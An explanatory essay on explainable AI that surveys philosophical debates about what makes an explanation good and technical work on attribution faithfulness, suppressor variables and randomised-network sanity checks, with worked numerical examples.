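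Their work also improves on Zednik's test for whether a heatmap answers a why-question. Suppose a model predicts traffic jams at a junction from camera images, and its rule is that activity in certain pixels makes a jam more likely. If the pixels are scattered over several cameras, nobody can relate the rule to traffic. If they show the turn-off onto a main road to the junction, people can see why the rule works, and can ask whether it will still work when roadworks divert the traffic. But if they show a car park in another part of the city, people will recognise it without knowing what it has to do with the junction. So to answer the why-question, people need knowledge about traffic as well as a feature they recognise, and studying the model more closely may not provide that knowledge.

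One worry about pragmatic theories is that anything could count as a good explanation for some purpose. Nyrup and Robinson discuss relatives who ask why a model predicts that a patient will not wake from a coma. They accept that if the relatives believe in astrology, and the only purpose is to help them tell a coherent story, information about the stars is a good explanation. They reply that people almost always want the story to be true as well, and that medical ethics generally requires doctors to tell patients the truth. Someone who objects to the astrology is objecting to the purpose, and should argue about that directly.

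Some philosophers give the audience a smaller role. In *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, Knoks and Raleigh endorse Juan Durán's view that different audiences need different information, but that this doesn't change what makes something a genuine explanation. The dispute is still open, at least in medicine, where *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) finds no explicit agreement on the foundations of explanation. It makes little practical difference to a bank or a regulator, because it is hard to think of a legitimate purpose that a false account of the model would serve. But a standard built on Nyrup and Robinson's definition would have to state separately that an explanation must be true.

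### Is a true explanation possible?

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2020) argues that XAI should not require explanations to be true, as philosophers of science traditionally have, because nobody can find the true causes of a single decision by a deep network. Páez proposes that XAI aim instead for understanding, which people can get from representations that aren't strictly accurate. An underground map distorts distances and the course of the tunnels, and passengers understand the network better because of these distortions. An engineer can understand why a bridge collapsed by using Newton's physics, which is strictly false.

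For Páez, the best way to understand an opaque model is through a simpler model that approximates it. The simpler model has to fit the original closely enough, come with clear information about where the approximation fails, and make sense to its intended users. Whether it makes sense to them depends partly on how much time they have to study it, a factor Páez says researchers had entirely neglected.

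The claim that true causal explanations are out of reach now looks too strong. Anthropic's researchers changed a language model's answer by swapping its Texas features for California ones. They found a true cause of that answer, though not a complete explanation of it.

The comparison with maps has a weakness too. Someone who draws an underground map knows the real tunnels and chooses what to leave out. Knoks and Raleigh point out that we have no such independent knowledge of a neural network, so we can't tell what a simplified model has left out or when the omission will matter. They still think simplified models can provide some genuine understanding, but they say we need a principled way to tell a useful simplification from an oversimplification, and they consider this a crucial open problem.

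Páez also disagrees with the idea that most people can manage without knowing how a model works internally. LIME and similar techniques show how outputs vary with inputs, and Páez writes that relying on this alone is like trusting an oracle. Future data may differ from past data, so people need some understanding of how the model works to know whether it will remain reliable. The tank story supports both sides. Officers who see the clouds highlighted know enough to stop using the network, even if they don't know how it works. But if the heatmap had highlighted the tanks, the officers still wouldn't know how the network would treat a tank with new camouflage.

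### Are social and moral values missing?

Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, objects that Zednik considers only what people need to know. Whether an explanation is acceptable also depends on social and moral values. The six roles leave out ethicists, policy-makers and social scientists, who also assess these systems.

Kasirzadeh gives the example of Nora, a competent job applicant whom a hiring algorithm rejects. Suppose the explanation is that Nora is a woman. Kasirzadeh says this is not a good explanation, even if it is true and Nora understands it, because the system should never have used gender. But that seems to be a fault in the decision rather than in the explanation. For Nora it might be an excellent explanation, since it is what a lawyer would need to challenge the rejection.

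A healthcare example is more convincing. Kasirzadeh cites a study of systems that allocate scarce care to the patients who would benefit most. These systems measured benefit by predicted healthcare costs, which harmed Black patients. Such a system could predict costs very accurately, so that f corresponds closely to f′, and still be unfair. The mistake was to use costs as the measure of benefit, and none of Zednik's four questions is about that choice. The same problem could arise in a bank. If past applicants born abroad defaulted more often, a model that penalises a foreign birthplace would be "appropriate" to its environment in Zednik's sense, though it may well be illegal.

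Zednik could reply that the explanation should show the examiner what the model does, and that the law then determines whether this is allowed. This works for the birthplace but not for the healthcare costs, because the examiner would also need information about the developers' decisions. Under Kasirzadeh's alternative, the explanation would cover which features the developers chose to represent a person, which data they trained the model on, and what mathematical goal they set for the training. This much detail would be excessive for a program that sorts dog photographs for fun, as Kasirzadeh agrees, but seems right for hiring or medical care. Such an explanation still wouldn't determine which values should prevail when people disagree.

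### Do people need an explanation at all?

A more radical objection is that explanations are often the wrong thing to ask for. Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues that "interpretable" has no precise meaning for algorithms, and that people often want interpretability only as a means to something else, such as justification or non-discrimination, in which case they should consider every way of achieving that end. A regulator worried about discrimination could submit pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's birthplace and compare the scores, without using any explanation technique. Grote makes a related argument in *The Allure of Simplicity*, that opacity in medicine matters to the extent that it threatens a model's performance on new patients or the decisions clinicians make with it.

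Zednik could call the regulator's experiment a way to answer a what-question, so this disagreement is partly about words. *EIS II*, a forum post on interpretability, uses Krishnan's argument to support a broad definition, under which any insight counts if it helps people learn or do something they want. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for giving up the concept, according to a summary by Pedeferri (2021), also titled *Against Interpretability*.

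Pedeferri also reports Krishnan's comparison with a person who is asked to justify an answer and responds by describing their neurons. The description could be true and still not justify the answer. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) base their position in *Justifiability and AI* on this difference. A *motivating* reason is what actually moved someone to act, while a *normative* reason is what counts in favour of the action. They think XAI promises motivating reasons and can't deliver them, because LIME and SHAP only construct a simplified account after the fact. They argue that people are owed a justification, which consists of normative reasons.

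Babic and colleagues take an American appeal court as their model. The appeal judge checks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not what really moved the trial judge. Similarly, a patient who is low in the queue for a kidney should hear reasons that could make this fair, such as other patients' greater need or better chance of a successful transplant. In one imagined queue, the first 50 places go to white patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the next 50 go to Black patients in their twenties who are in good health. This seems hard to justify, and we can say so without knowing how the algorithm works. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust an algorithm they don't understand if it is reliable and justifiable, much as they trust paracetamol although scientists still don't fully know how it works.

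Babic and colleagues are right that an explanation doesn't make a decision fair, but another of their examples shows why justification can't simply replace explanation. They imagine a transparent algorithm for allocating donated organs that weighs all the proper factors but also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding a system can reduce trust in it. But few patients drive red sports cars, so a review of who received organs could easily miss the rule, and people would find it only by learning what the algorithm does. They also concede that an appeal judge would have to consider evidence that the trial judge took a bribe. A good justification can fail if something improper decided the case, so somebody, not necessarily the patient, has to be able to check for that.

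## Whether an explanation is true of the model and of the data

Anyone checking whether an improper factor decided a case needs a true explanation. An explanation is true of the model if it correctly represents how the model produces its output. A heatmap that highlights pixels that made no difference to the output is not true of the model. A heatmap that highlights exactly the right pixels is true of the model, but it can still lead a doctor to a conclusion about a disease that is not true of the data, because people tend to read an explanation of a model as information about the world.

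Truth about the model is the faithfulness that MYCIN's printed rules had automatically. For trained networks, researchers have developed many ways to measure it.

### Three measures of faithfulness

Researchers can't look up which inputs a trained network relies on, so they usually test an explanation by changing the input and measuring the effect on the model's score. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares several of these tests. Let s(x) be the score for the output we want to explain, such as the probability that an email x is spam.

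Two of the measures suit explanations that select a set R of important features, such as a few words in the email:

- *Sufficiency* is s(x) − s(x with only R kept). It should be low, because the selected words should be enough to keep the score up.
- *Comprehensiveness* is s(x) − s(x with R deleted). It should be high, because the score should fall without the selected words.

*Infidelity* suits explanations that give every feature i a score φᵢ. It is the average, over many changes to the input, of

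(Σᵢ φᵢIᵢ − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

where Iᵢ is the amount that a change removes from feature i. The sum is the drop in the model's score that the explanation predicts, and the square brackets contain the drop that actually occurs. Infidelity should be low.

These checks can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, even though each sounds reasonable. Suppose a spam filter starts every email at 0.1. It adds 0.7 if the email contains "lottery" (A) or "jackpot" (B), with nothing extra for both, and adds 0.1 if it contains "free" (C). An email with all three words scores 0.9.

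| Selected words | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| C | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 |
| A and B | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 |

If the explanation may name only one word, A beats C on sufficiency, because "lottery" alone keeps the score at 0.8. C beats A on comprehensiveness, because deleting "lottery" doesn't change the score while "jackpot" is still there. Both results are correct, since "lottery" is enough for a high score but isn't necessary for one. An explanation that could name both A and B would do well on both measures.

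Infidelity can rank the same two explanations differently depending on which words we delete. If we delete one word at a time, the score drops by 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.1 for C. An explanation with exactly those values has an infidelity of zero, although it assigns zero to A and B, the two words that matter most. The Shapley values, which compare the email with an empty one, are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.1, and their infidelity is about 0.08. But if we delete all three words at once, the score drops by 0.8. The Shapley values add up to exactly that, so their infidelity is zero, while the other explanation's values add up to only 0.1, which gives it an infidelity of 0.49.

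Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen between any two of the three measures. They construct a four-feature model and three explanations of one of its outputs, and each explanation ranks first on a different measure. Adding a feature never lowers this model's score, so the disagreement doesn't depend on unusual behavior in the model.

Another popular check is whether the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline. Sarpong and Commey point out that techniques built to satisfy this condition pass trivially. The Shapley values in the spam example pass because they sum to 0.8, but scores of 0.1 for "lottery", 0.1 for "jackpot" and 0.6 for "free" would also pass, even though they badly misrepresent how the filter works.

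Haufe and colleagues report that developers who choose their own benchmarks can therefore choose a measure on which their technique looks particularly faithful. A claim that a technique is "more faithful" than its rivals means little without the name of the measure and the changes it is based on.

### A requirement left partly open

Shanklin and colleagues break down each measure into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results into one number. They rewrite eight published measures in this form, and the table shows six.

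| Measure | Altered inputs | What counts in the explanation's favour | How the results combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Many chosen changes | The predicted drop is close to the actual drop | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced by baseline values | Sets with higher total scores cause larger drops | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The selected features deleted | The score falls | Single comparison |
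| Area over the perturbation curve | The top-ranked features disturbed, a few more each time | The score falls early | Average |
| Sufficiency | Everything else deleted | The score stays high | Single comparison |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | Low-ranked features disturbed | The score hardly changes in either direction | Average |

The last column matters because doubling every score in an explanation leaves its faithfulness correlation the same but doubles its predicted drops, which usually changes its infidelity a lot. Correlation is therefore enough for someone who only wants to know which features matter more than others, but not for someone who wants to know how far the output will fall.

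The measures might differ for at least three reasons. They might all be measuring the same quantity imperfectly, or they might reflect rival ideas of what faithfulness is. Shanklin and colleagues favour a third reason, that faithfulness is a single requirement which leaves some details open. Everyone agrees that an explanation should make an accurate claim about the model. But an explanation that only highlights "lottery" doesn't specify its claim. It could mean that the word was enough to produce the score, or that the score would have been lower without it.

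On this view, people should choose the measure that fits their use, because no single measure is the correct one. A sender who wants an email to get past the spam filter has to know which words to delete, so comprehensiveness is the better test. An engineer who wants to know whether a single word can trigger the filter should look at sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues also work through a real use, the notices that American lenders must send to people they refuse.

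This seems right for the eight measures, and it is much more useful than reporting that they disagree. But the argument depends partly on how the team chose its cases. Their framework includes only measures that compare a fixed model's scores on different inputs, so they all measure faithfulness to the model's behaviour. Someone who thinks an explanation is faithful only if it describes the model's internal steps would reject all eight. Shanklin and colleagues recognise this rival conception and limit their conclusion to feature attributions and selected features. The disagreement about circuits may well be more fundamental.

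### Inputs the model has never seen

Another weakness of most of these tests is that deleting features produces strange inputs. Suppose researchers grey out a third of a photograph and the classifier's score for "dog" collapses. The grey area may have covered what the classifier relied on, or the classifier may never have been trained on photographs with large grey areas and would have responded badly wherever the grey area was.

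The marginal fill-in has the same problem with tabular data, where it can create what *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) calls "teenage grandmothers". Whether this matters depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants to map where the model switches from one decision to another can accept impossible cases, and a regulator may even want to know how a model treats unusual hypothetical ones. But if we want to know how the system works on the people it serves, its response to teenage grandmothers is irrelevant, and it would be unfair to penalise the model for handling them badly.

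One alternative, called ROAR (remove and retrain), is to delete the features from all the training data, train a new model, and see whether it does worse. The new model is trained on the altered images, so they no longer differ from what it has seen in training. But this tests a different model from the one being explained. If most spam contains both "lottery" and "jackpot", a filter retrained without "lottery" can rely on "jackpot" and do just as well, even if the original filter relied on "lottery".

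*AttributionLab* (2023) avoids both problems by testing techniques on networks whose workings are known in advance. The researchers design both the data and the network, so they know which pixels the network responds to. Designing the data alone isn't enough. If a square determines the right answer in every image, a network might still classify all the images perfectly from one corner of the square, and a heatmap that highlighted only that corner would be correct.

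A hand-built network provides a known right answer against which to check an explanation. If a technique fails this test, it can't be faithful to every model, but a technique that passes might still fail on a trained network, which is usually much messier. *AttributionLab* warns that testing only on designed networks may give biased results.

### What feature scores cannot reveal

Better tests would help people choose among techniques, but some limits apply to whole families of them. Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved the best-known of these limits in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), for techniques that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A technique is *complete* if its scores add up to the gap between the model's output and its baseline, usually an average output. *Linear* means, roughly, that if a model just adds up separate effects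 of its features, the scores follow from those effects.

A model with one feature is enough to show the idea. Suppose a bank estimates risk from income alone. An applicant's estimated risk is 0.50, and the average over all applicants is 0.30. A complete technique must then give income a score of 0.20, since there is no other feature to share the gap with. Now compare two models:

- In one, the risk falls if this applicant earns €1,000 more.
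- In the other, training has left a small bump in the curve, and the risk rises if the applicant earns €1,000 more.

Both models can have an output of 0.50 for this applicant and an average output of 0.30, so income gets an attribution of 0.20 in both. The applicant therefore cannot learn from this number whether a small raise would help. The same argument extends to models with many features by linearity.

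The theorem also assumes that the models come from a family rich enough for the function to bend near an input without changing its output there or its average elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models don't, because a linear model whose output falls near one applicant falls at the same rate everywhere.

Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues show that using the scores to infer how the model behaves can be no better than random guessing. Someone who ignores the scores and answers "a raise would help" at random 70% of the time will be right in 70% of the cases where it would help and wrong in 70% of the cases where it wouldn't. In the worst case, no rule for reading the scores gives a better trade-off between these two rates.

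The theorem is a worst-case result. It proves that the scores are uninformative for some models, but it doesn't establish how often a bank would end up with one. If a bank's model is smooth, SHAP may be a decent guide to it. But the person looking at the scores usually can't tell whether the model is smooth, because anyone who knew that much about it would hardly need the scores. The theorem doesn't cover LIME, because LIME's scores don't have to add up in the required way, but that is no evidence that LIME is reliable.

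Once we have a definite question, we can often answer it by testing the model directly, for example by entering the higher income and seeing how the output changes. For very small changes, the gradient (the slope of the model's output at that point) gives the answer. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend repeated queries of this kind, which can do better than complicated attribution techniques. This works well when there are a few changes to try, but it takes a lot of computation when the question covers many features at once. It also doesn't help someone who doesn't yet know which question to ask, though a heatmap can still suggest where to look.

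Feature scores can also fail on simple models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves an impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. The spam filter shows how this can happen. Deleting either "lottery" or "jackpot" alone has no effect, but deleting both lowers the score by 0.7. Separate scores for the two words would each have to be 0 to match the single deletions, yet add up to 0.7 to match the joint deletion, which is impossible. *Sum-of-Parts* recommends scoring groups of features, and here the group "lottery or jackpot" could get a score of 0.7.

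Correlated features are a problem even for someone who only wants a ranking. Suppose two columns in the bank's records are nearly duplicates, such as monthly income and annual tax. Many models will then fit the data about equally well, some relying more on income and others more on tax. If the bank retrains its model every month, a ranking that is faithful to each model may put income above tax in March and below it in April. The bank could keep the ranking fixed, but the ranking would then be wrong for some of the models, or it could decline to rank the two columns at all. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can avoid all three drawbacks. The proof is four lines long and has been checked with the proof assistant Lean. Rudin saw the existence of many equally good models as a reason for hope, since one of them may be simple, but it also means that an explanation of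 one model may not hold for its replacement.

### How an irrelevant feature gets the largest weight

People can draw false conclusions about the data from an explanation that is true of the model. Haufe and colleagues show this with a model simple enough to work out by hand.

One of their illustrations is a disease that affects blood pressure and is equally common at every age. Blood pressure also rises with age, so a high reading might be a sign of the disease or just of being older. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a problem with exactly this structure. Let y be +1 for a patient with the disease and −1 for one without it, with equal numbers of both. We measure blood pressure x₁ and age x₂ on scales where the overall average is zero:

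x₁ = y + η₁  
x₂ = η₂

The noise η₁ is the part of blood pressure unrelated to the disease, and its variance is 0.8. Age consists entirely of η₂, which has a variance of 0.5. The correlation between η₁ and η₂ is 0.8, because older people tend to have higher blood pressure. Neither depends on y, so diagnosing the disease from age alone would be no more accurate than tossing a coin.

The best linear model still uses age, in three steps:

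1. It predicts the noise in blood pressure from age. The best linear prediction is the correlation times the ratio of the standard deviations times age, which is 0.8 × √(0.8/0.5) × x₂ = 1.012x₂.
2. It subtracts this from the reading. What remains, x₁ − 1.012x₂, equals y plus leftover noise with a variance of 0.8 × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.288.
3. It rescales the weights so that their squares add up to 1, which means dividing both by √(1 + 1.012²) = 1.423.

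The result is

f(x) = 0.703x₁ − 0.711x₂

and the model diagnoses the disease when f(x) is above zero. Blood pressure alone would give the right diagnosis for about 87% of patients. With age, the model gets about 97% right, because most of the noise has gone. Yet age, which has no connection with the disease, has a slightly larger weight than blood pressure. If the readings were noisier compared with the spread of ages, its weight could be more than twice as large.

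A feature like age in this example is a *suppressor variable*. It has no association with the target, but it improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature. Age therefore differs from the watermark, which was associated with the correct label in the training data.

### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues propose a condition that would rule out such results. A technique has the *statistical association property* if it gives a feature xⱼ a non-zero importance eⱼ only when xⱼ, taken by itself, is statistically associated with the target y, meaning that the two are not independent. In practice, the importance must differ from zero by more than chance would explain. Meeting this condition is necessary for an explanation to be correct, but not sufficient.

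Wilming and colleagues worked out what popular techniques do in the two-feature problem. The table applies their results to blood pressure and age.

| Technique | What it gives age |
|---|---|
| Weights, gradients, relevance propagation | For a linear model, these come down to the weight, −0.711 |
| LIME | A score roughly proportional to the weight |
| SHAP with the marginal fill-in | −0.711 times the patient's age |
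| SHAP with the conditional fill-in | A score that is generally not zero and also depends on the patient's blood pressure |
| Integrated Gradients | A score that is not zero unless the patient's age equals the baseline |
| Counterfactual explanations | The smallest change that reverses the diagnosis alters age slightly more than blood pressure |
| Permutation importance, which shuffles a feature and measures the loss of accuracy | A positive score |
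| Partial dependence plots, which show the average output as one feature varies | A sloping line |
| Pattern, M-plots and FIRM | Zero |

So nearly all the techniques described earlier lack the property. The conditional version of SHAP is perhaps the most surprising failure, since it takes correlations into account. If we know only a patient's age, the expected output is the same as for everyone else. But if we already know the patient's blood pressure, learning the age changes the expected output, and the Shapley value averages over both orders of learning the two features.

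The three techniques in the last row succeed because they use the data as well as the model. Pattern, for example, measures how the model's output varies with each feature across real patients. Older patients have higher blood pressure, which raises the output, but their age lowers it by the same amount on average, so the covariance between age and output is exactly zero. A version of the Shapley value based on how much of the target's variation the features account for also assigns zero to age, as long as it uses the trained model and doesn't fit new ones.

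The problem also arises with more than two features. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) trained linear classifiers on synthetic images in which they knew which pixels carried information about the class. Most of the techniques they tested, including LIME, SHAP and relevance propagation, could not distinguish these pixels from suppressors. Because the benchmark was linear, it doesn't show how often suppressors mislead people about real neural networks. But real data contain many possible suppressors, such as the lighting in a photograph.

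### Which aims this defeats

An attribution to a suppressor gets in the way of several of the things people want explanations for.

*Checking a model against expert knowledge.* A doctor who knows that age has nothing to do with the disease might reject the 97% model because age has a high score, and perhaps replace it with the 87% one.

In scientific discovery, a researcher who doesn't know the answer might conclude that age is a risk factor. Wilming and colleagues describe a similar case in which the normal level of a disease marker differs between the sexes. The model uses sex to correct for this, and a clinician who sees that sex influenced the diagnosis may wrongly infer that one sex is more at risk.

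Haufe and colleagues point out that attributions can't distinguish between two reasons a hiring model might give weight to an applicant's sex. The model might be using sex to predict performance, or it might be removing a difference between the sexes from another feature, such as a test score, so that its output no longer depends on sex. A regulator looking for discrimination could therefore object to the weight that makes the model fairer.

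A watermark that appears equally often on images of every class can't help a classifier guess the class. But it covers part of the image, and a network may learn to subtract it. *Feature salience* (2026) explains that the watermark can then get a high score even though the model isn't using it as a shortcut. In the experiments, models trained on such balanced data did equally well whether the test images had watermarks equally often in every class, mainly in one class, or not at all. An engineer who sees a watermark highlighted in a heatmap therefore can't conclude that the model will fail without it.

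*Choosing interventions.* Counterfactual explanations can recommend changing a suppressor, which is one more way to change a prediction without changing the outcome.

The usual tests of faithfulness don't catch any of this, and they even reward it. If we delete age from the model, accuracy drops from 97% to 87%, so an explanation that gives age a high score will look more faithful than one that gives it zero.

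### Is the attribution right after all?

An obvious reply to Haufe and colleagues is that the model does use age. Age has a weight of −0.711, and changing a patient's age in the input changes the output. An explanation that left age out would be false. A reader who sees age in the explanation and concludes that it causes the disease has made a mistake about medicine, and it seems unfair to blame the technique.

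*True to the Model or True to the Data?* defends this way of thinking and tests it in two experiments. In the first, the researchers trained a model on records from LendingClub, an online lender, and ranked each applicant's features by their SHAP scores. They then set the top features to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when the scores used the marginal fill-in than when they used the conditional one. This result was almost guaranteed, because a feature's marginal score in a linear model is the amount by which the output changes when the feature is set to its average. But it does show that the marginal version is the one that answers the applicant's question.

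The other experiment used gene activity in patients with leukaemia. The researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, trained a model, and checked how many of the 40 appeared near the top of each ranking. Here the conditional version did better, because it shares credit among genes that are active together, whichever of them the model uses. That doesn't make it a safe choice for science in general. In this simulation the best model adds up the 40 genes, so it doesn't need any of the others to cancel noise. When there are suppressors, the conditional version also gives credit to features that have no association with the outcome.

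The same paper shows that an explanation can be true to the data but false of the model. The researchers trained a model to predict deaths within five years, without body mass index as an input. The conditional version still assigned importance to body mass index because it correlates with features the model does use, such as waist circumference. This could be useful to someone who suspects that a model has reconstructed a forbidden feature from permitted ones.

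So who is right about age? The disagreement mostly disappears once we say what we are asking.

| Question | Answer for age | Who might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Does the output change if someone alters the age entry and nothing else? | Yes | An engineer worried about typing errors |
| Would the model be less accurate without age? | Yes, 87% instead of 97% | A hospital deciding which data to collect |
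| Does the model tend to give older patients higher scores? | No | A regulator checking for age bias |
| Is the disease more common among older people? | No | A scientist looking for risk factors |

All four answers are true, and the first three are about the model. The weight of −0.711 is the answer only to the question about typing errors. Pattern's score of zero is the answer to the regulator's question and, in this example, also the right answer to the scientist's. Both numbers are faithful, but a chart that labels one of them "importance" misleads people because they have to guess which question the number is meant to answer.

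Even the word "use" is ambiguous. Haufe and colleagues give an example in which x₁ = y − x₂ and x₂ is independent of y. The best model adds the two features and gets y exactly. If x₂ changes in the real world, x₁ changes by the opposite amount and the output stays the same. If someone edits only x₂ in the input, the output changes. The model therefore uses x₂ if "use" means that editing the input value changes the output, but not if it means that a real-world change in x₂ does.

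Haufe and colleagues are therefore right that most attributions can't support the conclusions people draw from them about the world. But not every explanation needs the association property. They themselves mention a developer who wants to find all the features a model uses and remove the rest. For that developer, a technique that gave age a score of zero would be harmful.

The association property can also hinder scientific discovery, one of the aims it is supposed to protect. Suppose a disease occurs when a patient has exactly one of two gene variants, and half the population has each variant, independently of the other. Neither variant is associated with the disease by itself, so any technique with the association property must give both a score of zero, although together they determine the disease. *cc-Shapley* (2026) deals with this weakness of looking at one feature at a time, and argues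 that we need to know how the features cause one another. In the blood pressure example, both the disease and age affect the reading. Among patients with the same high reading, the younger ones are more likely to be ill, because their age doesn't account for it. Age therefore helps to predict the disease once we know the blood pressure, even though it is uninformative by itself.

Some researchers have tried to develop a single technique whose explanations are true of both the model and the data. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) proposes PatternLocal, which starts from a simple local model like LIME's and measures how that model's output varies with each feature among similar cases in the training data. It uses the model's output rather than the true diagnosis because using the diagnosis would explain the disease instead of the model. PatternLocal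 needs access to the training data and enough similar cases, which a patient or an outside auditor may not have.

The most helpful explanation for a single patient is probably "Your blood pressure is high for someone your age." This is true of the model, which subtracts the blood pressure expected at the patient's age, and it doesn't suggest that age causes the disease. Separate scores for blood pressure and age can't express it, however accurate they are. Writing it also requires knowing that blood pressure rises with age, which the weights alone don't show. If the two features were unrelated, the same weights would mean that being young was itself a sign of the disease.

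## Ruling out false discoveries and rival explanations

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found a small cluster of active points in the salmon's brain cavity.

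A brain scan typically consists of about 130,000 small volumes, called voxels, and the analysis tests each one separately. If a researcher counts a voxel as active when chance alone would produce such a strong signal only once in 1,000 tests, chance will produce about 130 "active" voxels in every scan, even a scan of a dead fish. The remedy is to correct for multiple comparisons by requiring stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. Bennett said in Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People* that the study was meant to persuade the minority of researchers who still reported uncorrected results.

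*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on explaining AI has the same problem and a deeper one that no correction can fix. It calls an explanation a "dead salmon" if a technique produces it for a system known to lack the relevant mechanism.

### Film reviews in an untrained network

The paper's own version of the dead salmon experiment uses BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers gave the model random weights, so it had learned nothing about language. They then fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged its activity over each sentence, and ran two common analyses.

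One analysis condensed each layer's activity into a set of summary values and tested whether each value correlated with the sentence's sentiment, positive or negative. Some correlations passed the usual 5% threshold, but the analysis repeated the salmon error of not correcting for multiple comparisons. With that correction, none of them is significant.

In the other analysis, probes trained on each layer predicted the sentiment of new sentences better than chance. Correcting for false discoveries would not help here, because the probes have probably detected something real. Even a random network gives each word its own consistent pattern of activity, so the average over a sentence still carries traces of words like "boring" and "wonderful". The probes' success therefore doesn't show that the network computed the sentiment.

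### What techniques find in random networks

Researchers were comparing trained networks with random ones years before anyone named the problem after the salmon. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) did this for saliency maps, a kind of heatmap. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a technique that produces much the same heatmap after the weights are scrambled can't help an engineer find a fault in what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the weights in three ways: all at once, layer after layer until none of the original weights remained, and in single layers with the rest left intact. In a separate test, they compared the heatmaps with those of a network trained on shuffled labels.

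Two popular techniques, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed because their heatmaps did not depend on the network's weights or training data, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). Such a heatmap can still look convincing. For example, a program that only traced edges would outline the dog in a photograph whether or not the network could recognise dogs.

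*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) made this verdict less certain. It used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object, and its heatmap for a random network looked clearly different from its heatmap for the trained one. The result of a randomisation test therefore depends on the images as well as the technique.

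Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares autoencoders trained on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with autoencoders trained on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described 100 sampled features from each autoencoder, and the team tested the descriptions in the usual way. In many settings, especially with the larger models, trained and random networks scored similarly.

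The features themselves differed. In an untrained network, one responded to the word "trainers" and another to "papers". Such features are easy to describe but involve hardly any computation. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in the random ones they stayed tied to one or a few. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found learned features, but they don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing more from a trained model than from a random one.

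*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) instead used a trained language model and made part of the autoencoder random. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting point. This autoencoder scored 0.87 on the description test, against 0.90 for a normal one. It scored 0.69 against 0.72 when a probe had to recognise a concept from a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 when researchers used the features to edit facts in the model.

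These numbers are less damaging than they sound, because "close" was a loose constraint. The directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with their starting points, which leaves room for a learned component of up to 0.6. When the team fixed the directions completely, the share of the activity's variance that the autoencoder could rebuild fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score fell to around 0.6. The probe did just as well with some of these fixed random directions as with learned ones, so its score is weak evidence of learning. The other two measures are somewhat better evidence.

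In the same paper, the team tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. Three of the designs accounted for about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common.

Even techniques that intervene on a network can produce false discoveries. Some researchers propose an algorithm that a network might use, then look for the network activity that holds each of the algorithm's intermediate values. To test a match, they copy that activity from one run to another, as in the search for circuits. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the output then matches the algorithm's prediction. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy above 80% on networks with random weights. It also reports near-perfect matches for Pythia models with random weights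 on a task that requires completing sentences like "Ana and Tom had lunch, and Tom gave the bill to" with the right name.

This was possible because the researchers allowed very complicated translations between the network's activity and the algorithm's values. They prove that, under reasonable assumptions, a perfect match always exists if the translation can be arbitrarily complex. The translation can then perform the computation attributed to the network, as an overpowered probe can. Most researchers allow only linear translations, which makes this problem less likely but may miss information that a network stores non-linearly.

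### How to test against a null model

A null model is a comparison system known to lack the mechanism that an explanation describes. *The Dead Salmons* sets out a test that works for almost any technique:

1. Choose a score that measures how well the explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy on new sentences.
2. Run the technique on the trained network and record the score.
3. Make a number of null models, B, for example by giving the same architecture new random weights each time.
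4. Run the whole technique again on each null model. A probe, for example, has to be trained afresh every time.
5. Calculate p = (1 + the number of null models that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1).
6. Compare the trained network's advantage over the null models with its advantage over guessing.

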